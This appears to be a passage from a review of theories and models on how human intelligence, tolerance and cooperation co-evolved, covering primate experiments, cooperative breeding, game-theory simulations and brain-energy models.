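Hare argues that the human combination of intelligence and tolerance evolved in two steps. Brains grew first, for reasons unrelated to friendliness. For example, bigger bodies may have protected early humans from predators, and brains grew along with bodies. Greater self-control was a by-product of larger brains. It could have made cooking possible, because a cook has to wait before eating, and cooked food would have supplied the energy for still larger brains. Much later, especially in the past 80,000 years, selection for friendliness within groups made people less emotionally reactive.

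This would explain why brain size reached the lower end of the modern range about 500,000 years ago, while art and advanced tools became common only about 50,000 years ago. People would have had the intelligence for both long before they were tolerant enough to make full use of it together.

Bonobos show that an animal can be tolerant without much self-control. According to Hare, they are particularly uninhibited in social situations. Yet when researchers put a few pieces of apple where one animal could easily have guarded them, bonobos new to the task worked together to get them and on average split them equally. Even the most experienced chimpanzees failed to cooperate for food that one of them could monopolise. Hare thinks humans are unusual because they combine low reactivity with strong self-control.

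The evidence for the first step is better than for the second. Primates with larger brains do tend to show more self-control, even though the tasks used to measure it have faults. The late date for friendliness relies on more lightly built faces, and the fox skulls give good reason to doubt that faces reveal temperament. Hare also assumes that selection for friendliness makes brains smaller, so he needs another cause for their growth. But the tame foxes' brains didn't shrink, so friendliness could have increased while brains were still growing.

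### Self-control without docility

In *Human Social Evolution*, Shilton, Breski and colleagues (2020) agree with Hare that self-control is important but think the comparison with domesticated animals is a mistake. They argue that selection favoured flexible control of the emotions. People can suppress anger when their group expects patience, and they can also work themselves up before a fight.

Shilton and colleagues compare humans with wolves rather than dogs. Wolves hunt in groups, and the whole pack helps to raise the pups. Dogs mostly live on human waste, and mothers raise their pups largely alone. In experiments, wolves cooperate better with other wolves than dogs do with other dogs, while dogs are more submissive towards people. Early humans had no master to obey, but they depended on one another for food and childcare, as wolves do. Shilton and colleagues also note that human brains,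 unlike those of most domesticated species, grew for most of our evolution. Emotional control depends partly on the outer layer of the brain, so selection for emotional control could have contributed to that growth.

Self-control, unlike a mild temper, is also useful for violence. A toolmaker needs it to keep working carefully after a bad strike. Someone who has just been insulted needs it to avoid hitting back, but can also use it to hide their anger and attack later, when the offender is asleep. Better self-control should therefore reduce reactive aggression without reducing proactive aggression, and might make planned attacks more effective. This is close to the combination Wrangham describes in humans, and it doesn't require selection for a milder temper.

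It also complicates the execution hypothesis, because executions could have selected for better self-control instead of a milder temper. To tell the two apart, researchers could measure people's heart rate and stress hormones while provoking them. Both should rise only a little in a mild-tempered person, but sharply in a person with good self-control, even if he doesn't retaliate.

The two probably work together. Hare cites a brain-imaging study in which women played a competitive game against other women who provoked them. When deciding how to punish their opponents, participants who startled easily showed less activity in regions used for thinking about other people's minds. A calmer temperament may make it easier to think before acting, though this correlation can't establish that.

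Shilton and colleagues' theory is hard to test because it's compatible with almost any amount of violence. They expect emotional control to increase aggression in some situations and reduce it in others, so both peaceful and warlike bands fit the theory. They could make it easier to test by specifying in advance which situations should produce more violence.

### The cooperative breeding hypothesis

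Among the other great apes, mothers provide nearly all the childcare. *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (2017) estimates that human fathers, grandparents and others provide about half of it after early infancy, on average across many cultures. In *cooperative breeding*, individuals other than the parents help to raise the young. According to *The emergence of emotionally modern humans*, this has evolved in 9 per cent of bird species and perhaps 3 per cent of mammals. Among primates, helpers provide much of the young's food only in humans and in marmosets and tamarins, which are small South American monkeys.

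The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy's *cooperative breeding hypothesis* holds that apes whose children grow so slowly and need so much food could not have evolved unless mothers had help raising them. According to Hare, more than 60 per cent of a child's metabolism goes towards brain growth at about the age of four. A mother who had to find all that food alone could raise very few children. Hrdy also points out that helpers need a motive, even if helping originally spread because the children were relatives or because the group punished people who refused.

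Judith Burkart and Carel van Schaik developed the part of the hypothesis that concerns intelligence. A helper has to look for opportunities to feed a child without waiting to be asked. They suggest that our ancestors already had the mental abilities of great apes when they acquired this motivation to help, and that the combination led to shared goals, teaching and language. Marmosets acquired a similar motivation but had only a monkey's mental abilities, which would explain why shared childcare didn't make them unusually intelligent.

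### An experiment on helping

In *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation* (2014), Burkart, Allon and colleagues tested whether shared childcare predicts helping in 24 groups from 15 primate species. The species were two lemurs, seven South and Central American monkeys, two macaques, two gibbons, chimpanzees and humans. The human groups were kindergarten children in Zurich aged four to seven, and the researchers tested them without their teachers present.

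Each group faced a sliding board with a treat on it, just out of reach. An animal could pull a handle to bring the board closer, but the treat was too far from the handle for the same animal to reach, and the board slid back as soon as it let go. So an animal could only get food for others, by holding the handle while they ate. Each group had five sessions of 70 trials, and the researchers counted only the last two, when the animals had had plenty of time to learn that pulling got them no food. In separate control sessions the board held no food, so the researchers could exclude animals that pulled the handle just as often for fun.

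The results varied widely. The group of lion tamarins delivered food in 98.6 per cent of trials in the last regular session, while the lion-tailed macaques delivered none in either of the last two sessions.

Burkart and colleagues then compared how well different traits predicted helping. They used a standard score, the AICc, that rewards a statistical model for fitting the data and penalises it for complexity. The table shows how much worse each model scored than the one based on shared childcare. By convention, a gap of more than 10 means a model has almost no support compared with the best one.

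| Predictor of helping | Gap without humans | Gap with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Shared childcare | 0 | 0 |
| Pair bonds | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Tolerance over food | 18.4 | 20.8 |
| Brain size | 19.9 | 29.3 |
| Hunting in groups | 23.6 | 29.4 |

Among the non-human species, those with larger brains helped slightly less, because the most helpful were tiny monkeys. More tolerant species helped slightly more. Neither brain size nor tolerance made a significant difference once the researchers took childcare into account. The children helped about as much as the pattern in other primates would predict, given how much humans share childcare.

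This is strong evidence against the idea that intelligence alone makes a primate helpful. The evidence for shared childcare is weaker than the table suggests. *Data simulations of Burkart et al. 2014* points out that 11 of the 15 species were represented by a single group, and groups of the same species can differ a good deal. In *Chimpanzees behave prosocially in a group-specific manner*, Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2021) found that chimpanzees did give resources to group members even though this put them at a disadvantage, and that more tolerant groups gave more. A researcher who tested only one of those groups could have reached the wrong conclusion about chimpanzees.

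Another problem is that marmosets and tamarins belong to the same family. *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid* notes that they were the only cooperative breeders in the sample apart from humans. The monkeys may all have inherited their helpfulness from one ancestor, along with many other traits that could explain it. The same paper reports unprompted helping in the azure-winged magpie, a bird that also breeds cooperatively, which makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to one monkey family.

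Bonobos offer a more direct test of self-domestication, because they are tolerant but don't share childcare extensively. If selection for tolerance produces helpfulness, bonobos should help. Verspeek, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2022), in *Adult bonobos show no prosociality*, gave 13 bonobos the group task and another test of giving. The adults didn't help in either, though younger bonobos delivered a little food in the group task. But Hare describes experiments in which bonobos chose to open a door and share their food, even with a stranger. Bonobos may find it easier to tolerate company at a meal than to work to feed another bonobo while getting nothing. Selection against aggression could produce this tolerance without active help.

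### Did Neanderthals share childcare?

Wrangham objects that other species of *Homo* probably shared childcare too, so it can't explain why only *Homo sapiens* became docile. The likely dates support him. *The emergence of emotionally modern humans* argues that the conditions favouring shared childcare arose among early hominins in Africa, long before our species existed. Hare reports that human newborns have only about 25 per cent of their adult brain volume, compared with 45 per cent in other apes, and that this helplessness probably evolved before our lineage split from that of the Neanderthals. Neanderthal mothers would therefore have needed help for the same reasons as human mothers today.

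Shared childcare doesn't require a gentle temperament either. Wolves bring food to other wolves' pups, but a pack's dominant female uses aggression to stop the other females from mating. The hypothesis therefore doesn't explain a late fall in reactive aggression well. It better explains why people started to feed and teach one another, and here an early date is an advantage, because brains were growing at the time and early helping would account for the shared work at Gesher Benot Ya'aqov 780,000 years ago.

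*Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* (2025) argues that shared childcare came near the beginning of this process. It rejects upright walking as the trigger because helpless newborns appeared much later. It also warns that large brains, helpless babies and shared care probably reinforced one another. More helpers would have allowed mothers to raise babies with larger brains, who would then have needed more helpers. This makes it very hard to establish what came first, and fossils of newborns are too rare to help much.

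### Children, apes and learning

In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Hare, Tomasello and two colleagues tested whether small children, with their larger brains, are better than apes at most mental tasks. They compared 105 children aged about two and a half with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks included finding hidden objects, comparing quantities and choosing the right tool. The social tasks involved copying a solution, following a gesture or working out what someone was trying to do. Children and chimpanzees both solved about 68 per cent of the physical tasks. Children solved about 74 per cent of the social tasks, and the apes solved about half as many.

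A later study followed two dozen chimpanzees and bonobos and a similar number of children from the age of two to four. Hare reports that the children were already ahead on social tasks at two and had almost perfect scores by four, while the apes had barely improved. On physical tasks, the two-year-olds were no better than the apes.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the apes, because the demonstrator was human. In the fox experiments, a human hand was enough to stop the control foxes from using a cue they could otherwise follow. But the results for children and apes still fit the view that children's early advantage is mainly in learning from other people. Much of what makes adults better at physical problems, from counting to using a lever, is knowledge they learned from others.

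Learning from others also requires them to tolerate the learner. Shilton and colleagues explain that someone making a complex stone tool, such as a handaxe, has to keep several intermediate goals in mind and adjust the plan after every flake. To teach this, an expert has to spend a lot of time with a novice, who gradually learns to notice the same angles and cracks in the stone. This is impossible if the expert chases novices away or the novice is too frightened to come close, however intelligent they both are.

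Chimpanzees seem to have this problem. They know when they need help and which partner is best at a task, but Hare reports that only a small minority of pairs tolerate each other well enough to work together, even for food they can easily share. No pair cooperated when the reward required active sharing or taking turns.

Tolerance could make a large difference to what children learn. Suppose a child has a 20 per cent chance of learning a difficult technique by watching one skilled adult. If two skilled adults let the child come close, the chance of learning it from at least one of them is 36 per cent. If ten do, it is 89 per cent. To do equally well with only two adults, the child would need a 67 per cent chance with each, more than three times as high. In a band with five children, having ten tolerant adults instead of two reduces the chance that no child learns the technique from about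 11 per cent to almost zero. The calculation assumes that each adult gives the child an independent chance, which exaggerates the benefit if they all demonstrate the same confusing method. Still, a friendlier group can know much more than a hostile one with the same brain size.

Cieri and colleagues rely on this idea when they link tolerance with the spread of art and advanced tools about 50,000 years ago. But people had been making handaxes for more than a million years by then, and if Shilton and colleagues are right about teaching, the toolmakers must already have been fairly patient with learners. Both views could be correct if early experts mostly taught their relatives and people only later became tolerant enough to learn from strangers.

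### The direction of cause

In the case of self-control, intelligence led to tolerance. Brains grew for another reason, which made restraint possible, but circumstances determined whether people used it to keep the peace or to plan a killing.

Shared childcare acts more like a common cause of intelligence and cooperativeness. It selected for people who wanted to help, and it supplied the food that children with large brains needed. Those children then made further help more valuable.

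Tolerance increases what people know by letting them learn from others. This can happen within a generation, before any genes change. It is less clear whether it then selects for larger brains, since people who can rely on what others know may manage with smaller ones.

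## Mathematical models of cooperation and brain evolution

Sharing food and knowledge could make a large brain more useful, because a clever person achieves more in a good team, or less useful, because someone else in the team can do the thinking. Which effect is larger depends on quantities such as how much energy brain tissue uses and how many people cheat. People seldom specify these quantities in verbal arguments, but researchers building a mathematical model have to choose values for them and can then see how cooperation changes as simulated brains grow. They can use the model to test whether a proposed cause would have the supposed effect, though not to establish what happened in the Pleistocene.

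### The social brain and Machiavellian hypotheses

The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its oxygen, so natural selection should shrink it unless it brings a large benefit. According to the *social brain hypothesis*, the benefit is the ability to live in a large group, where an animal has to remember who is related to whom and who supports whom in a fight. The *Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis* emphasises rivalry: animals that deceive others get more food and mates, which selects for better detection of deception, which then selects for more skilful deception. Neither hypothesis implies that animals with large brains are kinder. A population could become better at deception without cooperating more.

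The best-known evidence is that primates with a relatively large neocortex live in larger groups. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) cites a correlation of 0.48 to 0.61, but notes that the relationship does not hold outside primates. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) reviews several contrary results. In one study of primates, a fruit diet predicted brain size better than group size did. Among African mole-rats, solitary species have larger brains than social ones. A recent meta-analysis did find that more social animals tend to have greater cognitive abilities, though most of the studies it covers are on mammals and birds.

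Basava and colleagues then compared 79 species of octopus, squid and cuttlefish. Species that live in shallow water or on the sea floor, where food is more plentiful but more complicated to find, had larger brains. Brain size was not associated with measures of social life. Many of these animals live alone, and some eat their own kind, so considerable intelligence can evolve with hardly any cooperation. Hahn, Sergiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *The coevolution of cognition and sociality* that group life can even make intelligence less necessary, because it removes some uncertainties, though it creates others. For example, an animal that runs whenever its neighbours run doesn't have to spot every predator itself.

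### Evolving neural networks

McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, tested whether cooperation could select for intelligence without assuming in advance that intelligence is useful. They simulated populations of 50 individuals. An artificial neural network, a small program made of connected units called nodes, controlled each individual's behaviour. (It was minute compared with the language models that researchers now test in similar games.)

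A network used its own payoff and its opponent's payoff from the previous round to calculate its probability of cooperating in the next. It could have up to ten cognitive nodes, which combined the inputs, and up to ten context nodes. Each context node stored the last state of one cognitive node and returned it in the next round, so the network could build up a memory of its opponent. McNally and colleagues measured intelligence by the number of these nodes. A network with none either always cooperated or always defected.

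Each individual played a repeated game against every other individual. An individual's fitness was its average payoff per round minus a penalty for its intelligence, and fitter individuals had more offspring. Mutations could add nodes, remove them, or change the connections between them. The researchers ran the simulation ten times for each of two games, and each run lasted 50,000 generations.

One game was the prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators got 6 points each and two defectors got 2 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector got 7 and the cooperator got 1. The other was the *snowdrift game*, in which two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Each wants the other to shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. Two cooperators got 5 each and two defectors got 1 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector got 8 and the cooperator got 2. Some cooperation therefore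 survives in this game even without memory. In a population of 50, cooperators and defectors do equally well when 23 per cent cooperate.

Strategies like tit for tat evolved without anyone programming them in. Many retaliated only after two or more defections. Other networks cooperated at first and exploited their opponent later.

To measure selection for intelligence, McNally and colleagues calculated the covariance between fitness and the number of nodes in each generation. In the prisoner's dilemma, it was highest while cooperation was rising from near zero. In the snowdrift game, it was highest when cooperation was just above 23 per cent. This makes sense because intelligence is useful when partners differ or are likely to change, whereas a player gains nothing from a good memory if everyone around it always defects or always cooperates.

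The results also showed evidence of a Machiavellian arms race, in which players needed more intelligence to outwit others as the strategies in the population became more complicated. In the prisoner's dilemma, selection for intelligence increased with the frequency of tit-for-tat-like strategies when at least half of all acts were cooperative (a rank correlation of 0.55).

More intelligent populations did not cooperate more on average. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rank correlation between average intelligence and the frequency of cooperation was −0.2333. In the snowdrift game it was 0.0089, which is statistically significant only because there were so many generations. But in both games, cooperation varied more in intelligent populations, and their most cooperative periods had more cooperation than simpler populations ever achieved.

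### Tit for tat over ten rounds

A simpler calculation shows why cooperation can rise and then collapse. Suppose each pair plays the prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds with the payoffs above. Against a player who always defects, a tit-for-tat player gets 1 point in the first round and 2 in each of the other nine, an average of 1.9. The defector gets 7 in the first round and 2 in each of the other nine, an average of 2.5.

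| Average points per round | Against tit for tat | Against a constant defector | Against an unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 6 | 1.9 | 6 |
| Constant defector | 2.5 | 2 | 7 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 6 | 1 | 6 |

Tit for tat requires a memory, so suppose that it costs 0.2 points per round in extra brain. If a share *p* of the population plays tit for tat and the rest always defect, the average results are:

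```
tit for tat        = 6p + 1.9(1 − p) − 0.2 = 1.7 + 4.1p
constant defector  = 2.5p + 2(1 − p)       = 2 + 0.5p
```

Tit for tat does better once *p* exceeds 0.3 / 3.6, or about 8 per cent. In a population of 50, where players don't play against themselves, this means six individuals. With fewer than six, they meet one another too rarely to make up for the fitness they lose by having larger brains and being exploited in the first round. So selection can't start cooperation from nothing in this example. The first few tit-for-tat players have to arise by chance, or other strategies have to create conditions in which tit for tat can spread. In the simulations, the first intelligent strategies to spread in the prisoner's dilemma mostly defected.

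Tit for tat's success depends heavily on how long relationships last. If each pair meets only twice, the strategy must make up 35 per cent of the population to succeed.

Once nearly everyone plays tit for tat, everyone cooperates, and a player who cooperates unconditionally earns 6. Tit-for-tat players earn only 5.8, because 0.2 is deducted for their memory, so they slowly become rarer. A lone defector earns 2.5*p* + 7(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of tit-for-tat players. This is more than 6 once *p* falls below about 22 per cent, and defectors then multiply at the expense of the unconditional cooperators. If tit-for-tat players make up less than 8 per cent of those who remain, the population returns to constant defection.

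Intelligent players therefore create a peaceful population in which their intelligence lowers their fitness more than it raises it. How far this applies to humans depends on what else the brain is used for. The simulated networks only played one game. If people already need a good memory to find water or recognise poisonous plants, also remembering who cheated may hardly lower their fitness. Unconditional cooperators could then still become more common by chance, but selection wouldn't favour them over tit-for-tat players.

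The simulated players also couldn't choose their partners, punish anyone or hear about a stranger's reputation. McNally and colleagues suggest that intelligence which evolved through reciprocity could later make these behaviors possible. That might raise average cooperation, but they didn't test this in their model.

### Intelligence that makes cooperation more productive

In the repeated game, intelligence helps players decide when to cooperate, but it doesn't increase what they earn when both cooperate. Real hunters, by contrast, get more meat for the same effort if they can plan an ambush. *The coevolution of cooperation and cognition in humans* (Dos Santos and West, 2018) models this effect. Each member of a group can contribute to a benefit that everyone shares equally, and intelligence can increase how much a contribution produces.

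Without intelligence, selection favours contributing when

```
(b / n) × [1 + (n − 1) r] > c
```

Here *b* is the benefit from one contribution, *n* is the number of people in the group, *c* is the cost to the contributor and *r* is the average relatedness to the other members. The contributor's own share is *b*/*n*. The part in square brackets accounts for the shares that go to relatives, who carry some of the same genes.

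Suppose that ten people live together, and that each contributor gives up 0.1 to produce 0.5, which all ten share equally. The contributor gets back only 0.05, so unrelated people won't contribute. If they are as closely related as half-siblings (*r* = 0.25), the left side of the condition is 0.05 × 3.25 = 0.1625, which is more than 0.1, so cooperation spreads.

Now suppose that better cognition lowers an individual's payoff by 0.05 but raises the benefit from each contribution to 1.5. An intelligent contributor's own share of the extra benefit is 0.1, which is more than the 0.05 lost, so intelligence spreads as well. When everybody has it, contributors get back 0.15 for every 0.1 they give. They gain by contributing even if they live among strangers, so the situation is no longer a social dilemma.

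Dos Santos and West ran simulations for a million generations and reduced relatedness to 1 per cent halfway through. Cooperation lasted if intelligence had made it productive enough; otherwise, defectors took over. This result could explain how cooperation survived when human groups became larger and less closely related.

Group size has a limit, though. In the example above, a contributor's own share of the benefit falls below the cost of contributing once the group has more than 15 members. The limit is higher if intelligent people are particularly effective together. In the model, a moderately strong effect of this kind multiplies the benefit by 2.2, which would allow groups of up to 33.

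McNally and colleagues expected close kinship to hinder the evolution of intelligence, because relatives can cooperate unconditionally without needing to keep track of cheats. In the model of dos Santos and West, kinship helps intelligence evolve, because it provides the cooperation that intelligence then improves. The models don't contradict each other, because intelligence has a different function in each.

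Intelligence can also help people take more than their share. In another version of the model, dos Santos and West let more intelligent individuals exploit less intelligent ones. Intelligence spread more easily in this version, even among unrelated individuals, if there was already enough cooperation to exploit. It could persist without benefiting the group, because less intelligent individuals were exploited. Close kinship sometimes hindered the evolution of intelligence in this version, since exploiting relatives harms those who share one's genes.

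The hopeful result depends on dos Santos and West's assumption that intelligence makes shared work more productive. They suggest testing this among living hunter-gatherers. If skilled hunters help one another enough, a party of ten should succeed more than twice as often as a party of five. Researchers would have to rule out the possibility that small parties do worse because cheats are harder to see in them.

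### Contests with nature and with other groups

The kind of task a group faces may matter as much as how intelligence helps with it. *Collective action and the collaborative brain* (Gavrilets, 2015) compares tasks such as hunting, in which a group's success does not depend on its neighbours, with contests between groups for territory or mates. In the model, individuals inherit both how much effort they make for the group and how well they can collaborate. The ability to collaborate lowers an individual's fitness, apart from any benefits it brings.

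If *n* members each make an effort *x*, the group's total effort is *n*^α × *x*, where α is their collaborative ability. Eight people who each make an effort of 1 achieve a total of 2.8 if α is 0.5, 8 if α is 1, and about 12 if α is 1.2.

When the task was hunting, effort and collaborative ability usually stayed low. A group is unlikely to catch anything until its effort reaches a certain level, so the first people to try hard get very little in return, and everyone else can share the meat without helping. When groups competed with each other, both effort and collaborative ability evolved under a much wider range of conditions, because only the difference in effort matters in a contest, and a group that makes little effort can still beat one that makes less.

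Gavrilets concludes that our ancestors probably first became good at collaborating in order to fight their neighbours, and later used the ability to hunt large animals. This is close to Choi and Bowles's theory that altruism and war evolved together, but his theory also explains a rise in intelligence. Gavrilets argues that conflict has this effect only if some ability to collaborate already exists and the disadvantages of a larger brain aren't too great. That would explain why chimpanzees, which also fight their neighbours, haven't become human.

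Once everyone was taking part in the contests between groups, better collaborators put in the same effort. That effort was more effective, but so was their opponents'. In hunting, by contrast, people contributed more once they could collaborate well. Dos Santos and West point out that cooperation that depends on enemies might decline if conflict became rarer, because in the contest model intelligence doesn't make it in people's own interest to contribute.

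### When a partner's brain can replace one's own

The models described so far use an arbitrary penalty for intelligence. González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, used the brain's energy needs instead, which let them predict brain and body sizes in kilograms. In González-Forero's 2024 version, a kilogram of brain needs 313 megajoules a year, about ten times as much as a kilogram of most other tissue. A 1.3 kg brain therefore needs about 270 kilocalories a day.

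The simulated individuals are all female. At each age, a female's genes determine how she divides the energy available for growth between her brain, her ovaries and the rest of her body. Her brain uses part of its energy to learn and remember skills, which help her get more energy. She may face four kinds of challenge: finding food alone, finding food with a partner, competing with another individual, or joining a partner to compete with another pair.

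The researchers varied how often each challenge occurred and compared the resulting brains and bodies with those of extinct species. Difficult ecological challenges, such as finding food alone, favoured large brains. But brains reached human size only if the returns to learning also diminished weakly. If a forager learns the twenty most useful plants first, the twenty-first will usually help her less. But if her neighbours know how to make poisonous plants edible, another year of learning may be worth almost as much as the last. González-Forero therefore interprets weakly diminishing returns as a possible effect of culture, although the model does not include culture.

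This would help explain an odd feature of human childhood. McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, notes that in human children, unlike in other apes, brain growth takes priority over body growth, which keeps children small, vulnerable and unproductive for longer. The delay is worthwhile only if the skills bring a large benefit later.

In the model, competition between individuals could start an arms race in brain size, as the Machiavellian hypothesis predicts. But large brains needed so much energy that the arms race didn't lead to stable brains and bodies of human size. Cooperation made large brains less worthwhile, because a female could rely on her partner's skills instead of acquiring her own. The mix of challenges that produced *Homo sapiens* in the model included some cooperation, but the change from australopithecines to humans required much less cooperation and many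 more ecological challenges.

This seems to contradict dos Santos and West, in whose model cooperation makes intelligence more valuable. The models differ in how two people's abilities combine. If one person in a camp knows how to treat a snake bite, nobody else needs to learn. But if a hunt fails whenever one of the hunters misunderstands the plan, every hunter benefits from being intelligent. Human groups have both kinds of task, and nobody knows which was more common when brains were growing fastest.

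The energy-based model represents energy use more realistically but treats cooperation much more simply. Partners pool their skills, and neither can cheat or refuse to help. The researchers set how often individuals cooperated, so the model can't show whether larger brains would make them more cooperative. They also chose the mix of challenges for each extinct species to match its brain and body, so the good fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction made in advance.

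### How brains can grow without direct selection

González-Forero used the 2024 model to find out what selection acts on as the brain grows. In the model, a female's fertility is proportional to her number of mature ovarian follicles, and her chance of survival is constant. More follicles are therefore the only thing that directly increases her reproductive success. Her brain size changes according to an equation of the same form as the breeder's equation:

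```
change in brain size = sum over all ages of
      (covariance of brain size with follicles at that age
       × selection on follicles at that age)
```

If the covariance were zero at every age, the brain wouldn't evolve. In the simulation, people with larger brains tended to have fewer follicles early in life and more later. At one early stage, brain size at age 20 covaried negatively with the number of follicles at age 6 and positively with the number at age 30. Presumably a girl who puts energy into her brain has less for her ovaries, but the skills she learns bring in more energy when she is an adult. Selection for more follicles late in life then also favours genes for a larger brain.

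Over roughly three million simulated years, the adult brain grew from about 0.6 to 1.3 kg and the body from about 30 to 50 kg. Ecological challenges and the returns to learning affected this growth by changing the covariances between traits, without changing which trait selection acted on directly.

In the model, a larger brain helps a female to have more children, because it helps her to feed herself and so to produce follicles. The brain is therefore not a useless by-product. González-Forero calls the combined effect of all such routes "total selection", and at the start of the simulation it favoured a larger brain at every age. There is no direct selection for a larger brain because he assumes that only follicles affect fertility and that nothing affects survival. If a cleverer female were also more likely to escape from a leopard, there would be direct selection for intelligence.

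The model makes other unrealistic assumptions. Females reproduce without males and pass on copies of their genes, and the size of a newborn's brain can't evolve. The simulated children grow more slowly than real ones. The result also depends on the ancestral genes a population starts with. Under the same conditions that produced human-sized brains, a population with different ancestral genes evolved to have no brain. González-Forero says the model illustrates why human brain size could have evolved but hasn't established why it did.

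The result is still relevant to whether intelligence and prosociality share genes. The covariances come from how a growing body divides its energy, and they change with the environment. A genetic correlation between intelligence and prosociality could work the same way. It might be positive where clever children grow up well fed and generous, and zero or negative elsewhere. The model includes nothing like prosociality, so it gives no reason to expect either sign.

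### Culture with and without cooperation

If weakly diminishing returns to learning depend on culture, a model should include culture. Muthukrishna and colleagues built such a model, treating the brain as a store for useful knowledge of any kind, from finding water to deceiving a rival. They simulated 50 groups, each starting with 10 individuals, for 200,000 generations. Larger brains made early death more likely. The risk was 1 per cent for a brain of size 10 with no knowledge, and 25 per cent for one of size 50. Knowledge reduced the risk and let a group support more members. Individuals could acquire it by themselves or from others, and the tendency to learn from others could evolve.

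In the simulations, individuals continued to learn mainly by themselves under most conditions. Under a narrow range of conditions, knowledge, group size and brain size increased together, as they seem to have done in humans. This happened only when learners copied accurately and there was knowledge worth copying. Brain size and group size were more closely correlated in simulated species that relied on learning from others (0.72) than in those that didn't (0.42). This might explain why the correlation is found in primates but not in hoofed animals or carnivores.

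Culture was also more likely to grow when offspring were spread more evenly among individuals. If the most knowledgeable individuals had nearly all the offspring, brains grew quickly at first, but the population lost the variation it needed to switch to learning from others and was more likely to die out. A group that shares childcare, or stops a tyrant from taking most of the mates, would therefore have had a better chance of developing a rich culture. This is one way tolerance could have led to intelligence, though Muthukrishna and colleagues didn't simulate tolerance or let the distribution of offspring evolve.

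They also did not distinguish knowledge that helps the group from knowledge that helps one person at others' expense. Markov and Markov (2020) made this distinction in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*. In their simulation, individuals could invent or learn two kinds of skill: "Machiavellian" tricks, which gave an individual more of the group's food, and "cooperative" hunting skills, which won more food for the whole group. Both took up memory, and parents had to spend more food on a child with a larger memory.

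The populations began with almost no memory and no culture. Neither grew until someone with enough memory invented a sufficiently simple and useful skill. A larger memory then became an advantage, more skills survived, and this made an even larger memory worthwhile.

When only tricks were available, brains grew most if the whole population was a single group. Competition between groups limited brain growth, because tricks did nothing for the group and large-brained children took more resources to raise. When only hunting skills were available, brains stayed small in a single group, because the population soon grew until it was using all the available food even without these skills, so better hunting brought in no more. With many small groups in strong competition, hunting skills produced larger brains than tricks had in any setting.

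When both tricks and hunting skills were available, brains grew at every level of competition between groups. If groups competed strongly, hunting skills took over most of people's memory. Otherwise, people kept the two kinds of skill in about the same proportions as they invented them. Populations with large brains could therefore have very different cultures, and an archaeologist couldn't tell from brain size alone which was more cooperative.

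Markov and Markov add that a decline in physical aggression could make tricks more valuable. People who can't gain status by fighting may have to gain it by manipulation. Tolerance would then select for a kind of intelligence that doesn't make people more helpful.

The simulation leaves out some difficulties of cooperation. Everyone who had enough food went hunting, so nobody could learn to hunt and then stay at home. People also couldn't improve existing skills, although most human technology developed that way. The researchers chose many of the values arbitrarily and sped up evolution to fit it into 70,000 simulated years, so only the broad differences between the cultures are informative.

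### What the models imply for average cooperation

Average cooperation tends to rise in these models if intelligence increases a benefit that everyone shares, or if groups with better-coordinated members replace their rivals. It doesn't rise reliably when intelligence mainly helps individuals judge or outwit one another. None of the models includes temper, so they can't explain the decline in reactive aggression. The table lists each model's main assumption, direction of causation and effect on cooperation.

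| Model | Main assumption | Direction of cause | Does average cooperation rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNally and colleagues | Intelligence lets players respond to what others did before | A rise in cooperation selects for intelligence, which makes cooperation more variable | No in the prisoner's dilemma, hardly at all in the snowdrift game |
| Dos Santos and West | Intelligence makes shared work more productive | Cooperation among relatives comes first, then cooperation and intelligence favour each other | Yes, if the gains are large enough for the size of the group |
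| Gavrilets | Collaborative ability makes a group's effort more effective | Conflict between groups selects for collaborative ability | Yes in tasks such as hunting, but better collaborators don't try harder in conflicts |
| González-Forero and Gardner; González-Forero | Brains need energy and help to obtain it, and partners can rely on each other's skills | Ecological challenges and learning enlarge the brain, while cooperation makes it less worthwhile | Unknown, because the researchers fixed the amount of cooperation |
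| Muthukrishna and colleagues | Brains store useful knowledge | Knowledge, group size and brain size increase one another | Unknown, though groups become larger |
| Markov and Markov, tricks only | Learned tricks win a larger share of the group's food | Rivalry within the group enlarges the brain | No, because there are no cooperative skills to learn |
| Markov and Markov, hunting skills only | Learned skills feed the whole group | Competition between groups enlarges the brain | Yes, if competition between groups is strong enough |

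## Whether more intelligent people cooperate more

In McNally and colleagues' simulations, more intelligent populations did not cooperate more on average. Researchers have also looked for a link between intelligence and cooperation in living people, by comparing intelligence scores with behaviour in games, answers to personality questionnaires and criminal records.

### What differences among living people can test

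If the same genetic variants raise both intelligence and prosociality, people who carry more of them should tend to score higher on both. But the two traits could be positively correlated even if no gene affected both. For example, a child from a calm, prosperous home may get better schooling and also learn to share.

A lack of correlation wouldn't refute joint evolution either. Suppose some genetic variants once raised both traits, while others raised one and lowered the other. Selection for both traits would spread the variants that raise both until everyone had them. People would continue to differ for longer in the variants that involve a trade-off, because neither version is clearly better. The correlation among people alive today could then be negative even though intelligence and prosociality had risen together.

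Some theories predict no correlation between intelligence and cooperativeness among individuals. If Wrangham is right that bands used language to coordinate the execution of hot-tempered men, selection acted against those men whether or not they were clever. Differences among living people are also small compared with the change since *Australopithecus afarensis*, whose brain was about a third the size of ours.

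Studies of living people can show whether intelligence and cooperativeness vary together today, and how intelligence affects behaviour. If more intelligent people do cooperate more, it may be because they see more clearly that cooperation benefits them in the long run, because they have better prospects and so more to lose from a fight or a conviction, or because they care more about others. Only caring about others is a prosocial motivation. Someone who cooperates out of foresight or fear of losing a career would probably stop when cooperation no longer benefited them.

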